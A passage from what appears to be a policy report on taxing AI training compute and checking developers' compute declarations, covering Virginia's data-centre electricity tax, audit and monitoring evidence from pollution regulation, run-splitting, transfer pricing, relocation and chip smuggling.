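| All other operators pay, after refunds | $540 million | $568.4 million |

The firm saves $28.4 million, entirely at its competitors' expense, so the tax office has little financial reason to look for missing kilowatt-hours. The competitors have a strong financial reason to look, but they cannot see the firm's return. They could still report suspicions to the SCC, and they know the industry well enough to notice a new gas plant. Below the cap, the state would lose the money instead. Midyear, nobody knows for sure which case will apply.

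Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the revenue could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The state would then have reason to count electricity carefully up to $600 million in revenue, and perhaps to avoid upsetting the firms that supply it.

### The first collections

The state collected much less than expected at first. *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026) reports that the SCC told a Senate committee in October that the tax should have raised about $100 million for July and August, but only about $26 million came in. Officials were still optimistic about reaching $600 million for the year, according to *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026).

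Collections improved in October, when the state received $66.5 million. That brought the total for the first four months of the fiscal year to $91.4 million, according to Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. To reach $600 million by 30 June, the state needs about $64 million a month for the other eight months. If collections stayed at October's level, they would reach about $623 million, and operators would share a refund of up to $23 million. But October may be a poor guide because it could include late payments for the summer.

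The $26 million corresponds to about 2.4 TWh, or an average load of 1,600 megawatts over the two months. That is less than a third of the industry's estimated load in 2024, and nobody believes that data centres switched off most of their servers in July. The shortfall is not evidence of evasion, because suppliers had only weeks after a late budget to change their billing systems, identify the customers who owed the tax and send the money on. But a revenue total does not show whether missing tax is late or has been left out. A regulator who had used the first payment to estimate how much computing Virginia hosts would have underestimated it by a factor of three or more.

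### Power that nobody counts as mining

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers to earn digital coins, and electricity is their main cost. Since January 2022, Kazakhstan has charged them a levy on each kilowatt-hour they use. Many miners had moved there the year before, when China banned mining. Shortly before the levy began, the energy ministry estimated that unregistered miners might be using twice as much power as registered ones. If so, two-thirds of the electricity the levy was meant to cover was not being counted.

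The levy cannot have caused that gap, because it had not started, and at one tenge per kilowatt-hour (about a fifth of a US cent) it added little to the reasons for staying unregistered. But the gap shows a weakness in this kind of tax. An unregistered miner could pay its full electricity bill and still avoid the levy, because the amount owed depended on how the customer used the power. The authorities closed more than a hundred sites in early 2022, so inspectors could find miners once they looked.

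Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament in 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen power since 2020, at a cost of about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). Utilities can detect such theft by comparing the power that leaves a substation with the total on customers' meters, and they have an incentive to do so because they bear the loss.

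The average Malaysian site cost the utility about 330,000 ringgit. Assuming a price of half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is around 670,000 kilowatt-hours over the whole period, less than 1% of the electricity for one run of 10^26 FLOP. Someone can hide a few racks of mining machines in a shop, but a 100-megawatt data centre usually needs its own high-voltage connection, which the utility must plan years in advance. Stealing enough electricity to run one is therefore hardly possible.

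The classification problem carries over better to AI. Kazakhstan had to separate mining from other uses of power, and a government that taxed only AI training would have to separate it from other computing within a single building. Undeclared training would also be harder to detect than undeclared Bitcoin mining. Anyone can estimate the worldwide total of Bitcoin mining, including undeclared mining, from how quickly miners find new blocks, the batches of transactions that earn them coins. There is no comparable way to estimate the world's total AI training.

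### Auditors whom the firm pays

A government that does not trust firms' own figures may require an outside auditor. Whether this helps depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required large polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose the client.

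About half of the 473 plants in the experiment kept the existing system. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent staff who measured the same kind of plant found that 59% did, so the auditors reported roughly one violator in eight. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, much like the revenues that Spanish firms reported just below €6 million. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

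The regulator introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy for compute, because only a few developers train frontier models and the total cost would be small. Repeat measurements are harder to copy, because a second team can test a smokestack the next day while it is still emitting, but can only examine the records of a training run that has ended. Frontier developers and their auditors also have more to lose from a scandal than a textile factory in Gujarat, which may make them more careful.

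### Automatic monitors

If people misreport readings, a government can try to take them out of the process. Greenstone, He and colleagues studied such a change in China in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Cities used to report their own air quality, and local officials had a reason to report low figures because their superiors judged them partly on pollution. From 2012, the national government introduced monitors that sent their readings to Beijing automatically. Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could compare reported pollution just before and just after each switch.

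When cities switched to automatic monitoring, reported concentrations of PM10, a measure of fine dust, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. The air could not have become a third dirtier everywhere that day, so the old figures must have been too low, at about 74% of the automatic ones. Older equipment, rather than dishonesty, could explain some of the gap, though lower-income cities under-reported more.

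Compute reports at 74% of the true total would fall slightly outside the European Commission's 30% margin. On the even spread of model sizes assumed earlier, about 13% of models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would appear to fall below the threshold in California and New York. The 74% figure doesn't predict what developers would report, because the Chinese officials were not paying tax on their readings, but it shows how large a bias can become while every individual report looks plausible.

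Automation protects a reading after the sensor has recorded it, but does less to protect what reaches the sensor. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted environmental officials who had interfered with the air intake of automatic air-monitoring stations to lower the readings. The national government discovered this partly because the readings disagreed with those from nearby stations.

Monitors owned by the polluter are also a weaker check than monitors owned by someone else. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (2018), Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond compared automatic readings from Chinese coal plants with satellite measurements. Where the new limits were less strict, both sources showed a fall in sulphur dioxide. In the regions with the toughest limits, the plants' monitors showed a large fall that the satellite data did not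 confirm. Meter readings may therefore become unreliable as the incentive to misreport grows, so Virginia's low tax may reveal little about how meters would perform under a tax high enough to slow AI development.

### Machines that recognise the test

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for its diesel cars even though the test equipment worked correctly. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that software in the cars detected when they were undergoing the standard laboratory test and only then turned the emissions controls on fully. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

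Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference, without setting out to catch Volkswagen, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They measured the same quantity in conditions that the manufacturer had not prepared for.

The case weakens the earlier argument that one of a developer's many engineers would expose a false return. Volkswagen sold these cars in the United States from the 2009 model year, and the deception lasted six years in one of the world's largest companies. Only a small group of its engineers needed to know how the software worked. Many more people at a developer would know roughly how large a training run was, but far fewer would know what its tax return contained.

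An announced audit of compute could fail in the same way. Suppose an inspector measures how fast a cluster works during a visit and applies that speed to the whole run. If the chips work at 25% of their peak during the visit but at 40% for the rest of the run, the inspector's total will be 37.5% too low, even though every measurement was accurate. The slowdown might not be deliberate, because clusters also slow down during tests and repairs. An inspector would need readings from unannounced times or a continuous record, perhaps one produced by the chips.

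### Charging for missing data

Continuous records have gaps, and a firm that benefits from a low total has a reason to let its meter fail when readings would be high. Under the US acid rain programme, which began in 1995, power plants must hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and allowances cost money. Monitors in the smokestacks record emissions every hour. When data are missing, the EPA's rules require a substitute value that becomes less favourable to the plant the longer the gap and the less reliable the monitor has been.

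| Share of hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
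| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Same |

Suppose a plant with a reliable monitor loses two days of data. Its readings before and after the gap average 300 parts per million, and one in ten of its recent hours was above 420. The plant has to report 420 for the missing hours, which is 40% more than it probably emitted. If the rule used the plant's average instead, a plant would gain by losing the data for its dirtiest hours.

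Plants also have to test their monitors regularly against a reference method. If a monitor reads too low, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor, but it gets no reduction if the monitor reads too high. These rules make an accurate, working monitor the cheapest option, and plants have kept theirs running nearly all the time. Without a controlled experiment, it is hard to separate the effect of the missing-data rule from the effects of heavy fines and close supervision. The EPA could also check the readings against the amount and sulphur content of the coal a plant burned.

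A similar rule could work for compute logs. In the illustrative Llama run, 16,384 H100s ran for 75 days at 40% of peak speed and performed about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the logs for five days were missing, the regulator could assume that the chips had run at peak speed on those days. The total would rise by 10%, to about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and under a tax on FLOP the developer would owe 10% more.

Peak speed is a harsh assumption, but unlike a typical value, it ensures that no developer can gain by losing data, because the chips could not have run faster. However, some honest developers would appear to have crossed a threshold when they had not. For a safety regulator, this error is less dangerous than missing a real crossing, and the developer could correct it by producing the logs. But the rule requires knowing how many chips were running, and the missing logs might have been the only record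 of that.

### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

Suppose that a regulator has a trustworthy electricity reading for a data centre that drew 100 megawatts for 30 days, or 72 million kilowatt-hours. With the earlier assumptions, that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the calculation is

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 71,400 chips,

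71,400 chips × (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate of what such a site could do is well above the EU threshold and below the one in California and New York. Other reasonable assumptions lead to different legal results from the same reading.

| Assumption about the chips | FLOP from 100 megawatts in 30 days |
|---|---|
| H100s at 20% of peak speed | 3.7 × 10^25 |
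| H100s at 40% of peak speed | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| H100s at 60% of peak speed | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| H100s at 100% of peak speed | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Chips twice as efficient, at 40% of peak speed | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A true upper limit has to use the peak speed of the most efficient chips the site could contain. For H100s with 16-bit arithmetic, the limit is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and it rises as chips improve or if developers use shorter number formats. The limit can still rule sites out. A data centre that drew 10 megawatts for the same 30 days could not have done more than about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, so a regulator looking for a run of 10^26 could ignore it.

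Electricity data are much less useful for catching an understated total, because electricity the developer doesn't attribute to training could have powered something else. The data would rule out a claim of 3 × 10^26 FLOP from this site, but not a claim of 3 × 10^25. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 29 million kilowatt-hours, and the other 43 million might have gone to answering customers' queries, failed experiments or other tenants. The meter reading would be the same if the developer had actually used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model.

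The regulator can still ask what the other 43 million kilowatt-hours were for. If the developer says it was serving customers, its sales records should show roughly as much use, and a large difference would justify an audit. More frequent meter readings could also help distinguish training from serving customers. Power demand from answering queries tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity, while a large pre-training run keeps demand high day and night, with sharp swings when thousands of chips pause together. Virginia's monthly bills don't show these patterns, but many utilities record large customers' use every 15 or 30 minutes. The patterns are becoming less distinct, though, because developers can also run inference at any hour to generate synthetic data or attempts at reinforcement learning tasks.

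## Would firms split runs, shift them between affiliates or move them abroad?

A meter covers one site, and a cloud company's bill covers one customer. If a developer spread a training run over several sites and suppliers, every record could be accurate, but none would show the total. The developer could also change the price that one of its own companies charges another for compute, or train in a country that does not tax it. Many of these responses would be lawful avoidance. They affect different figures, some of which matter much more to a safety regulator than others.

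### Splitting to stay under a limit

A firm can gain by splitting its compute when a limit applies to each part separately. Under the illustrative progressive tax on research compute, a company with 10^27 FLOP owed $125 million because only the first 5 × 10^26 FLOP were untaxed. If the law treated two affiliates as separate taxpayers, they could divide the same research between them, each accurately declare 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the group would owe nothing.

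Some companies appear to have split up to reduce their value-added tax (VAT). When Japan introduced the tax in 1989, it let companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen use a simplified calculation that often lowered their bill. In *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (2009), Kazuki Onji compared company sizes before and after the change and found that companies clustered just below the limit. Onji attributes this to some large corporations turning parts of their business into separate companies.

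A British business must register for VAT once its annual turnover passes £90,000. In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (2021), Li Liu, Benjamin Lockwood and colleagues studied an earlier, lower limit and found more firms than expected just below it, mainly among those that sell to consumers. But more than 40% of the firms below the limit had registered voluntarily, because registered firms can reclaim the VAT on their purchases. A developer gets no comparable benefit from crossing a compute threshold.

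Britain's tax office can treat several businesses as one if they have close financial, economic and organisational links. The ruling covers only later sales, so the owners keep the tax they saved before it. A compute tax with an allowance would need a stronger rule that adds affiliates' compute together from the start.

Safety thresholds are harder to escape by splitting runs because they apply to a model, regardless of which companies worked on it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications to the compute used for the original training. The law binds anyone who "trained or initiated the training". Suppose one affiliate pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues with 5 × 10^25. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold, although neither affiliate reached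 it alone.

The EU also counts compute cumulatively, but its rule on modifications leaves a gap when the companies are unrelated. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold, and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The final model took 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company does not become a provider because it used less than one-third of the original compute. Neither company is clearly responsible for a model above the threshold, unless the Commission designates one. According to the European Commission, even a company that exceeds one-third has to document only its own changes and new training data, so its documentation would not cover the whole model.

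A developer cannot lower its compute count by releasing only a compressed copy of a large model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reports that distilled versions and quantised versions, which store parameters with fewer bits, carry the compute of the original. For distillation, this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusion of the compute used to train a teacher model, so it is less certain whether a small model that learned from a large one carries the large model's compute.

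Splitting does more damage to outside records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among cloud companies to "structuring", breaking up cash deposits so that no bank has to report them. Suppose a law required cloud companies to report any customer that used more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer that needed 69 million chip-hours for such a run could rent about 14 million from each of five companies. Each company would see about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so none would have to report the developer.

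American banking law deals with split transactions in two ways. A bank has to add up a customer's cash transactions within a day before comparing them with the $10,000 reporting threshold, and breaking up deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was legally obtained. A compute law could copy both rules, but cloud companies would have to report smaller amounts so that an authority could combine them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that detecting parallel parts of one run will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. They are unsure how likely developers are to split runs this way.

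### How far apart the chips can be

Developers already split training runs across sites for reasons unrelated to tax. Kryś and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. The largest runs need well over 100 megawatts, and a developer may find it easier to get that power in several places than in one. A regulator therefore cannot treat a split run as a sign of evasion.

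When several sites train a model together, each usually trains its own copy on different data, and the sites combine their changes after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges, and Kryś and colleagues report that this often reduces communication by a factor of up to 500.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a model with 12 billion parameters in this way across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional method. In separate experiments with Gemma 4 models, average scores on standard tests were 64.1% with the new method and 64.4% with the conventional one. The 12-billion-parameter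 model was small, about a thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

The largest training runs over ordinary internet connections have used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The compute used in such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that small projects can gather enough chips.

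Decentralized training runs could reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP much sooner than 10^26 FLOP. Another year of twentyfold growth would take the largest run from 6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The biggest network that Epoch AI found active in late 2025 achieved 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At that speed it would perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, slightly below the European threshold. It would need three and a half years to reach 10^26. No single electricity meter or cloud bill would cover a decentralized run.

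A compute tax would rarely make decentralised training worthwhile for a developer that can train in one place. According to Epoch AI, increasing the number of separate sites from one to eight lowered quality as much as dividing compute by 1.5. To make up for this, the developer of the $139 million run would have to spend about $69 million more on compute, while a 10% tax on the original run would be only $14 million. The loss of quality may shrink as methods improve, and a developer with fast fibre links between its data centres can avoid it by using the conventional method. Even so, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that developers will enlarge individual data centres to several gigawatts before they adopt decentralised training.

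### Changing the price between affiliates

Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other corporate groups hold chips in one subsidiary and develop models in another. When one part of a group charges another, the price is called a transfer price. The group is both buyer and seller, so apart from accounting and regulation, the price matters to it mainly because of tax.

Suppose an American developer buys about 70 million H100-hours from an affiliate abroad, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, when the market price is $2 an hour. The United States taxes the developer's compute spending at 10% and its profits at 21%. The table shows how the group's total tax changes with the price the affiliate charges, leaving out any deduction for the compute tax.

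| Price per chip-hour | Declared spending | 10% compute tax | Group's total tax if the affiliate's profits are taxed at 15% | Group's total tax if the affiliate's profits are untaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $70 million | $7 million | $2.8 million lower | $7.7 million higher |
| $2 | $140 million | $14 million | Baseline | Baseline |
| $3 | $210 million | $21 million | $2.8 million higher | $7.7 million lower |

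Lowering the price to $1 moves $70 million of profit to the United States. If the affiliate's country taxes profits at 15%, the extra profits tax is 6% of that sum, or $4.2 million, which is less than the $7 million saved on the compute tax. If the affiliate pays no profits tax, the extra tax is $14.7 million and the group would prefer a high price. A developer that makes losses owes little American profits tax, so it would usually prefer the low price.

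The chip-hours and FLOP are the same in all three rows, so a safety regulator that received either figure would lose no information. A regulator that estimated compute from spending could be badly wrong. At the market price, $70 million would buy 35 million chip-hours and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the threshold in California and New York.

Tax law in most countries requires affiliates to charge each other the price that unrelated companies would have agreed, but that price can vary widely. H100 rental prices ranged from $1.70 to $3.53 an hour within about a year. A group could also defend quite different figures by choosing which kind of contract to compare its internal arrangement with.

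Studies of profit shifting suggest that large companies take advantage of such opportunities. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimates that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. In havens, foreign-owned companies made about ten times as much profit per dollar of wages as local companies did, while in high-tax countries they made less than local ones. The study attributes the excess in havens to profits moved on paper.

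Their estimate includes profits moved through interest and royalties as well as prices. Some economists also think it is too high. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson have argued that some statistics used in this kind of research count the same foreign profits more than once.

*Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott, 2006) uses customs records to compare what American exporters charged affiliates and unrelated customers for the same product, in the same month and country. Unrelated customers paid about 9% more for commodities and 67% more for differentiated goods, whose prices are harder to compare. The gap was larger where the destination had lower profits taxes, as we would expect if firms were shifting profits.

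An hour on an H100 is more like a commodity than a custom machine is, so a tax office should be able to detect an extreme price between affiliates. It would have more trouble pricing a bundle of the newest chips, networking and engineering support that no other firm sells. In *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (2018), Ronald Davies, Julien Martin and colleagues found that a few hundred French firms exporting to ten tax havens accounted for most of the tax lost through transfer prices in their data. AI compute is also concentrated in a few large corporate groups, so a tax office could examine each group's internal contracts.

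### Replacing the firm's price

Norway avoids arguing about the price of each oil sale. Oil companies often sell crude to their own trading affiliates, and Norway taxes production profits at a marginal rate of 78%, so a low internal price would save them a lot of tax. A public board, the Petroleum Price Council, therefore sets norm prices based on what independent buyers would have paid, and the tax office uses these regardless of the invoice price. If a producer sells a million barrels to its trader for $60 each when the norm price is $70, its taxable revenue is still $70 million. Without the norm price, the group could have saved up to $7.8 million in Norwegian tax.

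A norm price of $2 per H100-hour would make the compute tax the same in every row of the table above. It would be harder to set than a norm price for oil, because crude has widely used benchmarks, while compute contracts vary in length, chip type and services. Rental prices also change quickly, so the authority would have to update the norm often.

A norm price still requires quantities to be measured separately. Norway meters its oil, and a compute tax would need reliable counts of chip-hours. The authority could also set a norm for utilisation, for example by treating every H100-hour as if the chip had run at 40% of its peak speed. A developer that achieved only 30% would then owe tax on 10^26 FLOP for a run that used 7.5 × 10^25. A tax office might accept that as roughly fair, but a safety regulator could not rely on the figure.

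The norm could still help the safety regulator indirectly. If the tax does not depend on the utilisation a developer declares, the developer has no tax reason to understate it. The regulator could then ask for the measured figure separately and use that, although a developer close to the threshold would still have a reason to choose a low one.

### Wyden's minimum receipts

Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts faces the same problem as a tax on spending. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no sales to tax, and a company that sells to an affiliate can choose the price. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, the August 2026 white paper by Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff, would deal with both cases by taxing either actual receipts or a deemed minimum, whichever was higher. The tax office would calculate the minimum by adding the year's expenses, such as rent,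 wages and electricity, to part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, then adding a profit markup typical of the technology industry.

Figures from Michel (2026), *Senator Wyden's AI Tax*, a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, can illustrate the method. A model data centre that cost $1 billion has annual revenue of $220 million and a profit margin of 15%, so its annual costs are $187 million. A 3% tax on its revenue is $6.6 million. If the operator sold everything to an affiliate for $100 million, the tax would fall to $3 million. With a markup of 15% on costs, however, the deemed minimum would be $215 million and the tax about $6.5 million, so the low internal price would save almost nothing.

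Michel objects that a tax on revenue ignores whether the firm can pay. In this example the tax takes a fifth of the profit, and it would take a larger share from a less profitable operator. A deemed minimum makes the problem worse, because a data centre that sold compute at a genuine loss would owe tax as if it had earned a normal return. The white paper suggests only a possible limited credit for firms that pay on the deemed minimum one year and on actual receipts the next.

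The minimum would apply to operators with very large holdings, for example more than $25 billion in data-centre assets. It would also apply to a data centre that sells more than half its services to one major customer, such as a firm that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. A group could not avoid the minimum by having another company own the building, because the rules would also cover financing and guarantees that amount to control. But the limits would leave out some developers with models above a safety threshold. A developer with a 10^26 run would spend an estimated $1.4 billion on research compute, so it would reach the $2 billion limit only if it also spent at least $600 million on serving customers.

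The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced the text of the draft bill on 23 October, together with a technical description. The package would also remove tax breaks for data centres, including research and development credits. If the removal covered compute that developers rent for research, it would end one of their few tax reasons to report high figures.

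The costs behind the deemed minimum could be more useful to a safety regulator than the receipts, because spending on equipment gives a rough idea of how many chips a site holds. But neither these costs nor a meter reading would show which models the chips trained.

### Moving the chips

Virginia is the best-documented case of a tax influencing where data centres go. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that about 90% of the industry used the sales tax exemption on equipment, which saved it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Companies told the auditors that the exemption was an important factor in choosing a location. Their representatives all said that letting it expire in 2035 would make it harder for the state to attract and keep data centres.

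These companies benefit from the exemption, so they had an incentive to call it important. The auditors also list a strong fibre network, reliable and cheap energy, available land and nearby customers among the reasons for northern Virginia's success. Still, the companies' answer is plausible, because the exemption saved them about $1.9 billion on $33.2 billion of purchases in the 2025 fiscal year, or 5.7%, and most competing states offer something similar.

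Virginia's electricity tax adds less than 1% to the cost of the illustrative $139 million run, too little to make a developer move. The state has also kept the much larger exemption. *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the state Senate's budget plan in June would have preserved the exemption while adding a fee tied to diesel generators. If data centres stay in Virginia, that will therefore be little evidence of how they would respond to a 10% tax.

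Taxes vary greatly between places where data centres already operate. In Michel's model, which draws on estimates by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a data centre pays 24% of its profit in tax in Charlotte, North Carolina (about $8 million a year), and 80% in Santa Clara County, California (about $26 million). Santa Clara nevertheless has one of the largest clusters of data centres in the country, partly because customers are nearby.

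JLARC notes that delays in sending data matter little for training large language models, so developers can put training sites far from established markets. A tax could therefore move training, the computing that safety thresholds cover, more easily than other computing. The move would take time because a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build and a large one also needs a power connection. In the first year or two, a developer could move training only to chips that already existed elsewhere.

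Firms couldn't avoid a national tax by moving between American states, but they could still have reason to move abroad. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that Wyden's plan doesn't reach foreign data centres. The white paper leaves the treatment of foreign data centres open, although it proposes a withholding tax on American payments to data centres in space that claim to be foreign. A similar tax could apply to payments for foreign compute on the ground, and it would give the tax office a record of what American customers bought abroad.

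Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has proposed a federal tax equal to 100% of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data centre (Bramwell 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). This would make location less sensitive to tax by ending competition between states through tax breaks, but foreign governments could still offer them.

### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

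Cryptocurrency mining shows how fast computing can move when a government forces it to. China did almost half of the world's Bitcoin mining in spring 2021, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which maps miners using data from the groups they join. After the government banned mining, China's recorded share fell to zero in July. Kazakhstan and the United States gained much of that share, and worldwide mining, which had fallen by about half, recovered by the end of the year.

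The zero was wrong, and in September the Cambridge figures put China back at about 22% of the world total. Some miners had apparently carried on in secret and disguised their location, so the map overstated the move. If a country's declared training compute collapsed after a tax, a regulator would also be unsure how much had moved and how much was still there.

AI training would probably move more slowly than mining did. A mining machine needs little more than power and a modest internet connection, while a training cluster needs fast networks and heavy cooling. China also banned mining, so miners could not stay and pay a tax. Most developers could stay and pay a 10% tax, and many would if moving meant months without their chips.

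### Tariffs and smuggled chips

A tariff on chips would tax compute when the hardware crosses the border. In January 2026 the United States introduced a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips, with exemptions that included chips for American data centres. Without the exemption, an importer would pay $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Spread over four years of continuous use, that is about 21 cents an hour, or roughly a 10% tax on a $2 chip-hour. The exemption removes that cost for most American training, but it makes the tariff depend on what the importer says the chip is for.

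If chip importers behaved like those in the Chinese trade data, a tariff 25 percentage points higher would be associated with declared imports less than half as large. Such a large difference is unlikely for frontier developers because they buy in bulk from a few manufacturers that keep their own sales records.

Smugglers can also move chips abroad, as they have under export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s ran in one place at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, enough for nearly five runs at the Californian threshold.

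In practice the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers, and some of the chips were less powerful. The smugglers were also evading a ban, and customers paid a premium for that. Evading a tariff would bring a much smaller reward, at most the tax itself. But the wide range of the estimate shows how little anyone knows about chips once they leave the normal supply chain, and a chip registry would have the same gap.

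### What the law can still reach

Moving a run abroad often lowers the tax without removing the safety duties. The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, and California's apply to the developer. A Californian developer that sells its models in Europe would therefore still be subject to both sets of rules if it moved its next training run from Virginia to another country.

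| Does it apply to the run? | In Virginia | In another US state | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | Yes | No | No |
| A federal tax on US data centres | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity record held by | Virginia's utilities and SCC | The other state's utility | A foreign utility |

To escape the safety laws as well, the developer would have to give up the European market and put the company itself outside California's jurisdiction. That would cost far more than the $14 million tax on one run, so few developers would do it for tax reasons alone.

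But the regulator's evidence would move abroad with the chips. The regulator could still demand a compute figure from the developer, and the European Commission could still fine the developer for a false one. To check the figure, though, the regulator would need the foreign data centre's meter readings, chip records and staff, and an inspector from Brussels or Sacramento has no general right to enter a building in another country. The developer's declaration might then be the only figure available, as taxpayers' own declarations were for the American income they misreported by more than half.

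The EU already has a similar problem with carbon emissions. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel and cement have had to pay for the emissions from producing them abroad, where European inspectors have limited powers. If an importer cannot supply verified figures from the foreign plant, the EU uses default values with a markup, so a producer with low emissions gains by opening its records. A safety regulator could likewise assume that foreign chips ran at peak speed until the developer produced verified records, as it might when logs are missing.

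## Which checks could catch a false compute report?

A rule that assumes peak speed until a developer produces verified records works only if somebody can verify them. Erben and colleagues divide verification into checking declared training runs and finding undeclared ones. Comparing records might expose a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP that a developer reported as 9 × 10^25, but it would not reveal a model trained in a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about.

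Researchers designed most of these checks for safety laws or for treaties between rival governments, and nobody has tried them under a compute tax. Treaty inspectors must assume that the other side controls the building, the chips and the staff. A tax office can demand documents, question employees and prosecute a false return, so a check that is too weak for a treaty may be good enough for a tax.

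### Comparing the developer's own figures

The easiest check is to ask the developer for the same compute total, calculated in several ways. One method counts from the chips and another from the model. Erben and colleagues suggest a third, which infers chip-hours from the energy that training consumed. The European Commission can already request the information for all three.

They would treat estimates more than ten times apart, or a conflict with the developer's other disclosures, as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so some margin is necessary, but a tenfold margin would be far too generous under a tax, because a developer could halve both its estimate and its tax bill and stay well within it. A tax office would do better to ask for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than about twofold.

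The developer supplies all the figures, so comparing them cannot reliably detect fraud. It does make fraud harder to organise, because a false compute total has to agree with the chip-hours, the amount of training data, the size of the model and the energy use, and different people in the company probably keep those records.

A regulator can also compare a model's performance with its declared compute. Larger training runs give a lower "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The relationship is regular enough that Erben and colleagues suggest inferring compute from test results. The method reveals no trade secrets, and it also works on undeclared models that are on the market.

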